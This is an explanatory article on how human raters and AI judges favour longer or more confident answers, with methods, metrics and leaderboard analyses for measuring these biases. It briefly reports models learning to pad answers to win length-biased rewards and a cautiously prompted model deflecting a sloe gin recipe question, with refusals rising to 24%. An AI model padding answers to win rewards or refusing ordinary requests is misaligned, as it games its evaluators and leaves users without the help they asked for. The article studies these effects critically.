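# Verbosity and assertiveness biases in human raters and AI judges

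## What human raters and AI judges do, and when a preference counts as a bias

Verbosity bias and assertiveness bias are two errors that can occur when comparing AI-written answers. Verbosity bias, or length bias, means favoring a longer answer by more than its added content is worth. Assertiveness is how confidently an answer is worded, regardless of its accuracy, and assertiveness bias means favoring confident wording for its own sake. Both biases can affect human raters, who score AI answers or pick the better of two, and the language models that now do much of this work in their place.

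Developers use the resulting labels from human raters and AI judges both to train models and to rank them. If the labels favor padding, training produces models that pad, and a wordy model can rise in a ranking without becoming more useful.

### How raters compare answers

In pairwise preference annotation, a rater reads a question and two answers and marks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Most training pipelines then discard the strength of the preference and keep only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength in training, but the Llama 3 team stopped doing so when the benefit shrank.

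With absolute ratings, each answer gets its own score. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers two answers at a time but had them score each from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important, and averaged four scores per answer. Ratings can easily be converted into preferences by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Preferences can't be converted back into ratings, because a comparison has a winner even when both answers are bad. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

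A single label also doesn't show why the rater chose it. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in the same answers, then estimated how much each kind lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it far less, probably because a refusal is obvious while a false claim takes time to check. Length and tone are also easy to see, so they are tempting shortcuts for a rater in a hurry.

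### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is trained on preference labels to give an answer a numerical score. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer that produces a single number to an existing language model. They need a reward model because training a chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) involves scoring far more answers than people could read. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

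The labels contain comparisons, though, and the reward model has to produce scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects them:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, and σ, the logistic function, turns the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The algorithm adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset.

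Only the difference between two reward model scores affects the predicted preference. Scores of 12 and 11 give a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, as does any other pair one point apart. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

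The formula doesn't represent why the rater chose A. If raters pick the longer answer in 55% of pairs and length is the only feature the reward model detects, the penalty is lowest when the longer answer scores 0.20 higher, because σ(0.20) is about 0.55. The model's predicted probability then matches the raters' rate, but a developer who uses the model to select the higher-scoring answer will get the longer one every time. Real reward models detect many other features, so the effect is rarely this extreme, but selecting by score can still amplify a small preference in the labels.

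### What an AI judge does differently

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score answers or pick the better of two, using criteria given in the prompt. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to be judged, C is the context combined with it, such as a prompt template, and P is the language model that generates the evaluation E. The evaluation may be a score, a choice or a sentence of explanation. A prompt for comparing two answers can offer only those two options, add a tie, or split the tie into "both good" and "both bad". Earlier research that Gu and colleagues review found that AI judges agree more closely with people when they compare two answers than when they assign scores.

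Researchers do not always distinguish judges from reward models. Gu and colleagues list reward models among the roles of a judge, and Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, call both "preference models". "Evaluator" can refer to either when the difference is unimportant. In the notation of Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, a reward model takes a question and one answer and returns a number, while a prompted judge takes the question with both answers and returns a choice. The order of the answers can therefore affect a judge but not a reward model that scores each answer alone. A judge's criteria can be changed by adding a sentence to its prompt, whereas a reward model needs more training.

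Reward models mostly score outputs during training or select the best of several drafts. AI judges mostly rank finished models on benchmarks, but they increasingly also produce the preference labels that people used to provide, largely because AI labels are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. That rule needs testing for length and tone, since human raters may have systematic leanings too.

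A well-known judge prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, instructs the judge to consider "depth" and "level of detail", but a few lines later instructs it not to let length influence the verdict. These instructions are awkward to follow together because the judge has to distinguish detail from mere length.

### When a preference is a bias

Take the question "How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the refrigerator?" and four answers to it.

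| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Concise | They keep for up to one week. |
| Padded | Hard-boiled eggs are a convenient food that many people like to prepare ahead of time. As for how long they keep in the refrigerator, the answer is that they keep for up to one week. |
| Confident | I am confident that they keep for up to one week. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I think they keep for up to one week. |

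All four answers give the same fact. The concise one is also a plain statement, which expresses neither certainty nor doubt. The confident one adds a strengthener, a phrase that expresses certainty, and the hedged one adds a weakener, a phrase that expresses doubt. An evaluator that regularly picks the padded answer over the concise one has a length bias, because the extra words don't help the person who asked.

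An answer can also be longer because it adds a condition instead of padding: "They keep for up to one week, if you refrigerate them within two hours of cooking." Preferring this longer answer is good judgment, because someone who left the eggs on the counter overnight needs to know the condition.

Pairs in real studies seldom differ in only one way. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length bias with a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise and a version about four times as long. Most of the added length is inflated phrasing, such as "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles. But the long version also mentions jogging, cycling and a daily minimum of 30 minutes, and its claim that people "may" benefit is more cautious than the short version's flat statement that exercise works. A rater who prefers the long version could be responding to the length, the added advice or the more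 cautious tone.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality that an evaluator perceives into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information, which tends to grow with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons, so adding length without information did not help. The result explains much of why long answers win, but it does not establish that they deserve to, because the researchers used conditional entropy, which measures how much information an answer holds but not whether the reader wanted it.

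Some datasets can't show whether evaluators prefer length itself or the quality that comes with it. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one built to be better in 99.3% of pairs. Human raters identified the better output 66.9% of the time, so they would have done much better by always picking the longer one. That evidence doesn't justify calling a preference for length a bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by using two kinds of pair: answers set against expanded versions with no new facts, and complete answers set against copies cut to about 40% of their length. An evaluator that judges only by length picks the longer text in both, while one that judges by content picks the complete answer over the cut one but has no reason to favor the expansion.

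Whether a preference for confident wording is a bias depends on how well the confidence matches the system's accuracy. Suppose a system is right about six times in ten on a certain kind of question. "I'm not sure, but" then gives the reader a reason to check the answer before relying on it, and an evaluator that rewards the system for deleting the phrase is rewarding the loss of useful information. If the system used confident wording only where it was nearly always right, that wording would be a fair clue to accuracy, and an evaluator could reasonably take it into account.

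Hedging can also take the place of an answer. Hosking and colleagues varied assertiveness by instructing models either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. One model given the cautious instruction was asked how to make sloe gin. It said it didn't know much about it, explained how to make ordinary gin, and suggested looking up a recipe. A rater who marks that answer down is objecting to the missing recipe. Outright refusals rose from 3.5% of answers under normal instructions to 24% under the cautious one, and the researchers left refusals out of their main comparison because they confounded the ratings. The researchers preferred a "humble" model, with high quality and low assertiveness, to a "confidently wrong" one. Their raters overlooked more errors in assertive text.

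### Inheritance, amplification and divergence

Bharadwaj and colleagues assume that an ideal evaluator would pick the padded or jargon-filled version about as often as people do. That is a sensible standard for a tool meant to stand in for human raters, but raters can be biased themselves, and comparing the tool with them cannot reveal a bias they share.

Three terms describe how an evaluator's bias may relate to the raters'. Inheritance means that the evaluator has a bias because the human labels used to train it had that bias. Amplification means that the evaluator's bias has the same direction as the raters' and is larger on the same pairs. Divergence means that the evaluator's bias has the opposite direction, or exists where the raters have none. Inheritance is a claim about cause, but anyone with both sets of verdicts on the same items can check for amplification or divergence without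 knowing how the evaluator was trained.

Suppose raters see 100 pairs in which the longer answer adds only padding, and they choose the longer answer in 55. Ignoring sampling error, a judge that chooses the longer answer in 70 of those pairs amplifies the raters' bias. A judge that chooses it in 55 matches their bias, and one that chooses it in 40 diverges from it by favoring shorter answers.

Published figures show similar patterns, although they come from ordinary answers, where the effects of length and content aren't separated. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, the preference for longer responses was 17.3% among AI judges and 12.9% among people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses 11.3 points more than humans did, while Qwen2.5-7B favored them 1.9 points less. The Qwen result does not by itself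 show a preference opposite to that of humans, because the model may still favor longer responses, only slightly less than they do.

The match at 55% is weak evidence for inheritance. It does not even show that the judge and the raters agree on individual pairs. Both could have a 55% preference across 100 pairs and still make the same choice in as few as 10. Studies therefore report both skew, the share of pairs in which an evaluator prefers the version with more of the tested feature, and miscalibration, the share in which it disagrees with the human majority.

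Even if a judge agreed with human raters on every pair, that wouldn't show that its preferences came from human feedback. They might have come from its pretraining text or from a prompt that asks for detail. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two different language models, Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and community. Training on one set of about 77,000 preferences narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The experiment measured values, so it isn't direct evidence about length or tone, but it shows that a reward model can have preferences that didn't come from its raters.

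The other two judges in the example are also consistent with inheritance. The one at 70% could have learned a 55% preference from human labels and exaggerated it, as happened with the reward model that always selected the longer answer. The one at 40% could have learned the same preference and lost it when its developers later trained it to be brief. To test for inheritance, researchers have to change the human labels, keep the rest of the training the same, and see whether the bias changes too.

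## How to design a test that separates length and tone from quality

A test for length or tone bias needs pairs of answers that differ in length or tone but not in quality. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so researchers either adjust for the other differences statistically or write the pairs themselves. Of the three common designs, regression on existing votes is the weakest, rewriting answers to change one feature is stronger, and combining padded answers with cut ones is the strongest.

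### Regression on naturally occurring pairs

Public voting sites supply large numbers of ready-made comparisons. On Compar:IA, a site run by the French government, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 of these votes by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

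Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models that wrote the answers. Each Δ is the difference between the answers in one measured feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, and its γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Because each model has its own β, the γ for length is not inflated just because some good models write long answers.

Long answers also tend to have more bold text, lists and headings, and a regression can't cleanly divide the credit among features that occur together. When bold text was the only formatting feature in the regression, having one standard deviation more of it than the rival answer was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when the researchers added four other formatting features, and to 11%, on a slightly smaller set of votes, when they also added length and several measures of language.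 Odds 11% higher would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. None of the three figures is the definitive effect of bold text, because each depends on which other features are in the regression. A single coefficient can also average over very different cases. For example, extra length was associated with winning far more strongly among short answers than among answers that were already long.

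A bigger problem is that the formula has no term for correctness or completeness. If longer answers are more complete, the coefficient for length will be positive even when voters care only about completeness. Zilinskas and colleagues accept that their data fit two explanations. Presentation may sway voters, in which case adjusting for it removes a bias, or stronger models may write better-structured answers, in which case adjusting removes real differences in quality.

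Using answers from a single model doesn't separate length from quality. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had one model write 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts and asked GPT-4 to compare them. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, but the researchers did not call that a bias, because the longer answers might have been better. Statistical adjustment can't separate length from quality either when the two nearly always go together.

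Regression is more useful for removing the effect of length from a test of another feature. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) includes the difference in word count as a control, then calculates how much the other feature changes an answer's predicted chance of winning when the word counts stay the same. Studies of tone in natural answers need a control like this because hedges add words.

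### Rewriting an answer to change one feature

An experimenter can instead have a language model make an answer longer and "change nothing else", then compare the evaluator's reactions to the two versions. The question and the facts stay the same, so a difference in score should be due to length. In practice the rewriter also fixes spelling, tidies lists and smooths the prose. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, devised a procedure that corrects for these side effects by rewriting twice. (The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator.)

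One of their examples started as a carelessly typed forum answer about the controls in video games:

1. A reward model scored the original short answer at 0.117.
2. The rewriter made the answer longer. The new version also had tidier sentences and proper capital letters, and it scored 0.155.
3. The rewriter made the longer version shorter again. This version was short, like the original, but tidy, like the longer one. It scored 0.147.
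4. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and ignored the original's score.

If we compared the longer version with the original, we would attribute a gain of 0.038 to length, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.007. About four-fifths of the apparent gain remained after the rewriter shortened the answer again, so most of it probably came from the rewriter's tidying.

In symbols, with r for the reward model's score and Re for the rewriter, the effect of length on one answer y is:

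- if y is short: r(Re(y, longer)) − r(Re(Re(y, longer), shorter))
- if y is long: r(Re(Re(y, shorter), longer)) − r(Re(y, shorter))

Averaging over many answers gives the overall effect. Reber and colleagues also average separately over the short answers that were lengthened and the long answers that were shortened, because the gain from lengthening may not equal the loss from shortening.

The researchers checked the double-rewrite procedure on a feature that should not affect a reward model's scores, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, so that the two features went together. One such review scored −7.6. When the rewriter changed the opening to a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When the rewriter changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original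 with the first rewrite would make an opening vowel look 2 points worse than a consonant, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the feature under test. Fixing typos meets the first assumption, because the rewriter does it whether it is lengthening or shortening. Changes in content may not meet it. A rewriter tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, so these side effects don't cancel.

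Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to build 100 pairs for each feature they studied. For length, they instructed the rewriter to make the response longer but change nothing else. Yet the longer version in their exercise example contains advice that the short version lacks. Rewriting twice removes the rewriter's habits of style, but it doesn't guarantee that the longer version has the same content as the shorter one.

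Someone therefore has to check the pairs for differences in quality. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), graduate students in computer science compared 250 padded answers with the originals, three students to a pair, on four five-point scales where 3 meant "equivalent". The researchers were looking for padding that had made an answer worse. Padding that makes an answer better is just as damaging to a test of length bias, because it gives evaluators a good reason to prefer the longer version. Quality ratings are also a weak check, since the raters may themselves like long answers. Listing the claims in each version and comparing the lists would be safer.

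Tone is easier than length to change without changing the content, because "I am confident that" adds no facts about the subject. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that varies the tone of answers already known to be right or wrong. GPT-4o inserted the 20 strengtheners and 20 weakeners that language models use most, and people corrected any that sounded unnatural. For pairwise comparisons, EMBER pairs each of three versions of a right answer (plain, strengthened and weakened) with each of the same three versions of a wrong one, for nine combinations. The plain versions kept their original wording, so EMBER relies on its human editors, rather than a second rewrite, to keep out other differences.

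### Padding an answer and cutting one

An evaluator's preference for padded answers doesn't show whether it can recognize content at all, so *Judging the Judges* also uses cut answers. In its 50 expansion pairs, a concise answer of 64 words on average is paired with a padded version of about 178. In its 25 truncation pairs, a complete answer of about 485 words is paired with a copy cut to about 182. The experimenter knows in advance which answer in each pair is better.

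| What the evaluator responds to | Concise answer against padded version | Complete answer against cut copy |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Chooses padded | Chooses complete |
| Content only | Calls a tie or chooses concise | Chooses complete |
| Brevity only | Chooses concise | Chooses cut |
| Neither length nor content | No preference | No preference |

The test needs both truncation and expansion pairs, because an evaluator could pass the truncation pairs by always choosing the longer answer and the expansion pairs by always choosing the shorter one.

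The two columns together can't show why an evaluator chooses both the padded and the complete answers. It may be following length alone, or it may recognize missing content and also favor padding. A third kind of pair, in which the shorter answer contains more, would separate these explanations. For example, "They keep for up to one week, if you refrigerate them within two hours of cooking" has 16 words, while the padded answer about hard-boiled eggs has 35 and leaves out the condition. An evaluator that follows length alone would choose the padded answer, while one that gives enough weight to content would choose the shorter one.

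The pairs still need checking. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs in *Judging the Judges*, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. The study kept these pairs and counted a preference for whichever answer was longer. This labels the longer answer correctly, but the pairs are still flawed because that answer is the original, not a padded version of it. Counting the words before running the test would have caught the problem. Cutting can also affect the result, because a copy that stops partway through an explanation may lose for ending abruptly rather than for what it leaves out.

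### Four measures on the same 100 pairs

Suppose an experimenter has 100 pairs, each with a concise answer and a padded version that contains the same facts. Raters choose the padded answer in 45 pairs, an AI judge chooses it in 60, and both choose it in 35. Therefore, only the raters choose it in 10 pairs, only the judge chooses it in 25, and neither chooses it in 30.

| | Judge chooses padded | Judge chooses concise | Total |
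|---|---|---|---|
| Raters choose padded | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Raters choose concise | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

**Skew** = pairs in which the longer answer wins / all pairs

The raters' skew is 45% and the judge's is 60%.

**Miscalibration** = pairs in which judge and raters disagree / all pairs

Miscalibration here is (25 + 10) / 100, or 35%. The difference between the two skews is found by subtracting the same two cells instead of adding them, which gives (25 − 10) / 100, or 15 points. Miscalibration therefore measures all disagreement, while the difference in skew measures only how far the disagreement favors one side.

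**The accuracy gap by length** treats the raters' choice as correct and compares the judge's accuracy in two situations:

Accuracy gap = agreement where raters chose the longer answer − agreement where raters chose the shorter one

The judge agrees with the raters in 35 of the 45 pairs where they chose the padded answer (78%) and in 30 of the 55 where they chose the concise one (55%). The gap is about 23 points, and a positive gap means the judge's errors tend to favor the longer answer.

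Saito and colleagues apply the same idea to error rates. They take the judge's error rate where people chose the shorter answer and subtract its error rate where people chose the longer one. In the example, 25/55 − 10/45 is also 23 points, with the same sign. The two measures match only if the judge has to pick a winner, because a tie is neither an agreement nor a choice of the wrong answer. Saito and colleagues also recommend plotting agreement against the size of the length difference. The gap depends only on which answer is longer, so a pair that differs by five words counts the same as one that differs by 500.

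**The verdict switch rate**, which EMBER introduced for tone, requires running the judge twice, once on plain answers and once with a strengthener or weakener added:

Verdict switch rate = correct-to-incorrect changes + incorrect-to-correct changes, as a share of all items

Suppose the experimenter adds "I'm not sure, but" to every padded answer and runs the judge again, keeping the raters' original choices as the standard of correctness. The judge switches away from the padded answer in 20 pairs. The raters had chosen the padded answer in 12 of these, so those verdicts change from correct to incorrect, while the other 8 change from incorrect to correct. The verdict switch rate is 20%.

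The switch rate counts changes in both directions together, so EMBER also reports the change in accuracy, which is the incorrect-to-correct changes minus the correct-to-incorrect ones. In the example, accuracy drops only 4 points, from 65% to 61%, while the judge's skew drops 20 points, from 60% to 40%. The padded answers lost many wins because of the weakener, but many of those wins had been errors. When a judge grades one answer at a time, EMBER reports results for right and wrong answers separately. A judge that becomes harsher loses accuracy on right answers and gains it on wrong ones, so a combined figure could hide the change.

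A judge's accuracy can also stay the same while its individual verdicts change. In EMBER, adding strengtheners to correct answers written by GPT-4 left GPT-4-turbo's accuracy as a judge unchanged, but 3.8% of its verdicts changed, half in each direction.

EMBER tests correctness against facts, which don't change when a hedge is added. But a hedge might change which answer raters prefer, so an experimenter who uses preferences as the standard should also ask raters about the hedged versions.

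### How much 100 pairs can show

A skew measured on 100 pairs is imprecise. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 5 points for both the raters and the judge. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 35% to 55% for the raters and 50% to 70% for the judge. The raters' interval includes 50%, so they may have no preference about length.

These two intervals overlap, but that doesn't mean the judge and the raters might have the same skew. They saw the same pairs, and McNemar's test uses that fact. It ignores the 65 pairs where they agree and asks whether the 35 discordant pairs divide evenly. If the judge and the raters had the same underlying skew, a discordant pair would be equally likely to fall on either side. The actual division is 25 to 10:

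χ² = (|25 − 10| − 1)² / (25 + 10) = 196 / 35 = 5.6

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance a little under 2% of the time, so the judge probably favors padding more than the raters do. The size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 26 points. The accuracy gap is even less certain, with an interval of 5 to 41 points, because each of its two percentages comes from only about half of the pairs.

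Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. If discordant pairs are as common as in the example, 100 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 16 points, and 400 pairs give the same chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. *Judging the Judges* reports a detection limit of 4 to 5 points with 400 items. It compared two prompts for the same judge, which disagree less often than a judge and a group of people do.

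All these calculations assume independent pairs. Ten padded answers to one question provide less evidence than ten answers to ten questions, and repeated votes by one person provide less evidence than the same number of votes by different people. Zilinskas and colleagues could not check for repeated voters because the Compar:IA data do not identify users.

### Two ways to misread the measures

A judge can disagree with raters on every pair even when their skews are equal and the accuracy gap is zero. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, raters choose the padded answer in 50 and the judge chooses it in the other 50. Both skews are 50%. The judge never agrees with the raters, whether or not they chose the padded answer, so the accuracy gap is zero. Only miscalibration, at 100%, shows the disagreement.

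The accuracy gap can also appear when the judge has no length bias relative to the raters. Suppose the raters and the judge each choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, independently of each other. The judge then agrees with the raters in 70% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer, but in only 30% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one. The gap is 40 points, even though the judge and the raters favor length equally.

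More generally, if the judge's choices are independent of the raters', the gap is 2s − 1, where s is the judge's skew. The gap does not depend on the raters' own skew. A second group of raters that had the same 70% preference and chose independently of the first would produce the same 40-point gap.

The gap behaves this way because it treats every choice by the raters as correct. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, use the same formula for AI judges of answers about images. They define a parallel gap for informative answers and state that they treat human annotators as unbiased, which makes the human gap zero by definition. Saito and colleagues defend using people as the baseline by arguing that a judge that replaces human raters only has to reproduce their choices. Even so, a large gap is not evidence that the judge amplifies the raters'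 bias. To test for that, an experimenter should compare the judge's skew with the raters' skew on the same pairs. Measuring a second group of raters against the first would also show how large a gap people produce.

The accuracy gap is also a weak measure on natural pairs because longer answers tend to contain more information. To test for this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair, then equalized the lengths. The gap for informative answers shrank but remained large, so an accuracy gap based on length may partly reflect a preference for information.

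### Choices about raters

The number of raters per pair matters most for miscalibration. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgments per pair and used the majority. They scored agreement as 1 when all three raters matched and as 2/3 when only two did. After they removed pairs with ties or fully split votes, agreement on the length pairs averaged 71.9%, while three people choosing at random between the two responses would average 75%. The majority choice on any single length pair was therefore close to arbitrary, and a judge's failure to match it is little evidence against the judge. Arbitrary labels push miscalibration toward 50% however good the judge is.

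Estimates of skew are less affected, because chance errors on individual pairs average out over many pairs. An experimenter who mainly wants to measure skew should spend the budget on more pairs, and one who wants to measure miscalibration should spend it on more raters per pair. Having a second group rate the same pairs also helps, because it shows how much raters disagree with each other. If the two groups disagree on 30 pairs in 100, a judge that disagrees with one of them on 35 is not unusual.

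Majority voting can exaggerate a bias. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer, a majority of three will choose it about 65% of the time. If a judge gives one verdict per pair, the rate at which it chooses the longer answer should therefore be compared with the rate among individual votes, not majority decisions.

Whether raters may call a tie affects the result more than it might seem. For a padded answer with no new facts, a tie is arguably the right verdict, so forbidding ties forces raters to invent a preference. Dropping ties from the analysis, as Zilinskas and colleagues did, discards the cases in which voters saw no winner. Suppose raters choose the padded answer in 45 pairs, choose the concise one in 35 and call 20 ties:

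- Counting a tie as a vote against the padded answer, as the formula of Bharadwaj and colleagues does if taken literally, gives a skew of 45%.
- Dropping the ties gives 45/80, or 56%.
- Splitting the ties evenly gives 55%.
- The score in *Judging the Judges*, which subtracts the share for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one, gives +10 points.

The same votes can look like a preference for brevity or for length. Reporting all three counts avoids the problem. Ties also have to be counted the same way for the AI judge as for human raters. Because a judge may favor whichever answer comes first, researchers usually show it each pair in both orders, and the two verdicts can conflict, which can produce a tie. Saito and colleagues recorded a draw in those cases, while EMBER averaged the results.

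For tests of tone, the most important choice is whether raters know the right answer. EMBER's human raters judged whether an answer was correct, using a reference answer. Each group of three raters saw only plain, only strengthened or only weakened answers. This design can show whether people disregard tone when they know the right answer, but not how they treat a confident answer when they don't know it, as is usually the case when someone asks a chatbot a question.

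Time has a similar effect, because a rater who can't check a claim has little to go on except how it sounds. Bharadwaj and colleagues planned for three to four minutes per submission and required a written reason for each choice. That much time is enough to compare two short answers with the same facts, but it may not be enough to find an error in a confident one. An experimenter can measure the effect of being able to check claims by randomly giving some raters a reference answer, others time to search, and the rest neither. The AI judge needs the same conditions and instructions. If its prompt asks it to consider "level of detail" and the raters' instructions do not, a difference in skew between the judge and the raters may come from the wording of the task.

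## How strongly human raters favor longer answers

People who compare two AI answers pick the longer one more often than not, but the size of the preference varies widely. The longer answer won about 56% of the human comparisons in one early training dataset and 72% of the decisive votes in a public test from October 2026. Almost all of the evidence comes from natural answers, where the longer one may also be better, so it doesn't show how much of the preference is bias.

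### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public voting site similar to the French site Compar:IA. In the summer of 2024, some of its rankings looked odd, with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in sixth place and Claude 3 Opus in sixteenth. *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, tested whether presentation could explain this. It added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression behind the ratings: the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

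Length enters the regression as a relative difference:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A 20-token gap counts as 0.02 on this measure when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but as 0.33 when they are 40 and 20 tokens long. LMSYS then standardized the measure, so its coefficient gives the effect of a difference of one standard deviation.

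The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A coefficient of 0.249 means 28% higher odds of winning, so a longer answer that would otherwise have a 50% chance of winning has a 56% chance. This equals about 43 points on the Arena's rating scale, where 400 points correspond to tenfold odds.

Much of raters' apparent preference for lists was a preference for the long answers that contain them. When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, and the coefficients for headings and bold text also rose. Leaving out formatting instead barely changed the coefficient for length, which went from 0.249 to 0.267.

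The adjustment left the top two models in place but moved several others:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for length moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while adjusting for formatting moved it up eight, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. The coefficient measures how voters respond to a given difference between answers. A model's change in rank also depends on how unusual its answers are and how many other models have similar ratings.

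The length coefficient was stable over the following months. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis in April 2025 with emoji and emotional tone as extra features and found a length coefficient of 0.238. The next largest effect was a penalty of 0.043 for a negative tone. The adjusted ranking became the site's default view in May 2025.

Style affects votes differently when models answer from web searches, according to an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena returned its search leaderboard to unadjusted ratings while it studied the difference. A length coefficient estimated from ordinary chat may therefore not apply to other kinds of answers.

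### Other voting platforms

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a similar comparison in its own chat application. Users occasionally see a second model's answer beside the one from the model they are talking to, and pick one. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), when two answers differed by 2,000 tokens, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%. The remaining 13% or so were presumably ties. Excluding ties, the longer answer won about 77% of these comparisons.

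Those are raw win rates, so they include any difference in quality between wordy and concise models. When Scale AI adjusted for length, the two models with the longest answers on the platform fell in the rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. A few heavy users can't have produced the pattern, because people with fewer than 20 comparisons each accounted for 95% of the total. The users were not typical of the public, though, since 89% had been to college and their median age was 31.

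*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both raw win rates and regression coefficients. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors at a conference and online compared the chatbots' answers in blind votes. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Each of these groups had between 88 and 220 votes, so chance could easily explain the difference between 57% and 50%, but not the difference between 81% and 50%.

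The agents then received the votes on their own chatbots, trained for three more days, and submitted new versions for a second round of voting. The regressions from the two rounds look quite different from the Chatbot Arena results:

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
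| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The RSI Arena figures are imprecise because they rest on only about 800 votes in the first round and 1,100 in the second. The 95% interval for length runs from −0.036 to 0.370 in the first round, which includes both zero and the Chatbot Arena value, and from 0.242 to 0.559 in the second. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to nearly zero, which suggests that any one coefficient from a sample of this size is weak evidence.

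A length coefficient of 0.169 implies that the longer answer has a 54% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, yet longer answers won 72% of the votes. The raw figure is higher partly because the weakest chatbots often gave very short answers. One had a median answer length of 61 tokens, and a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150 characters. The regression attributes much of its losing record to the chatbot itself rather than to length. That may be right if the answers were also bad, but if voters disliked them mainly for being short, the regression understates the effect of length.

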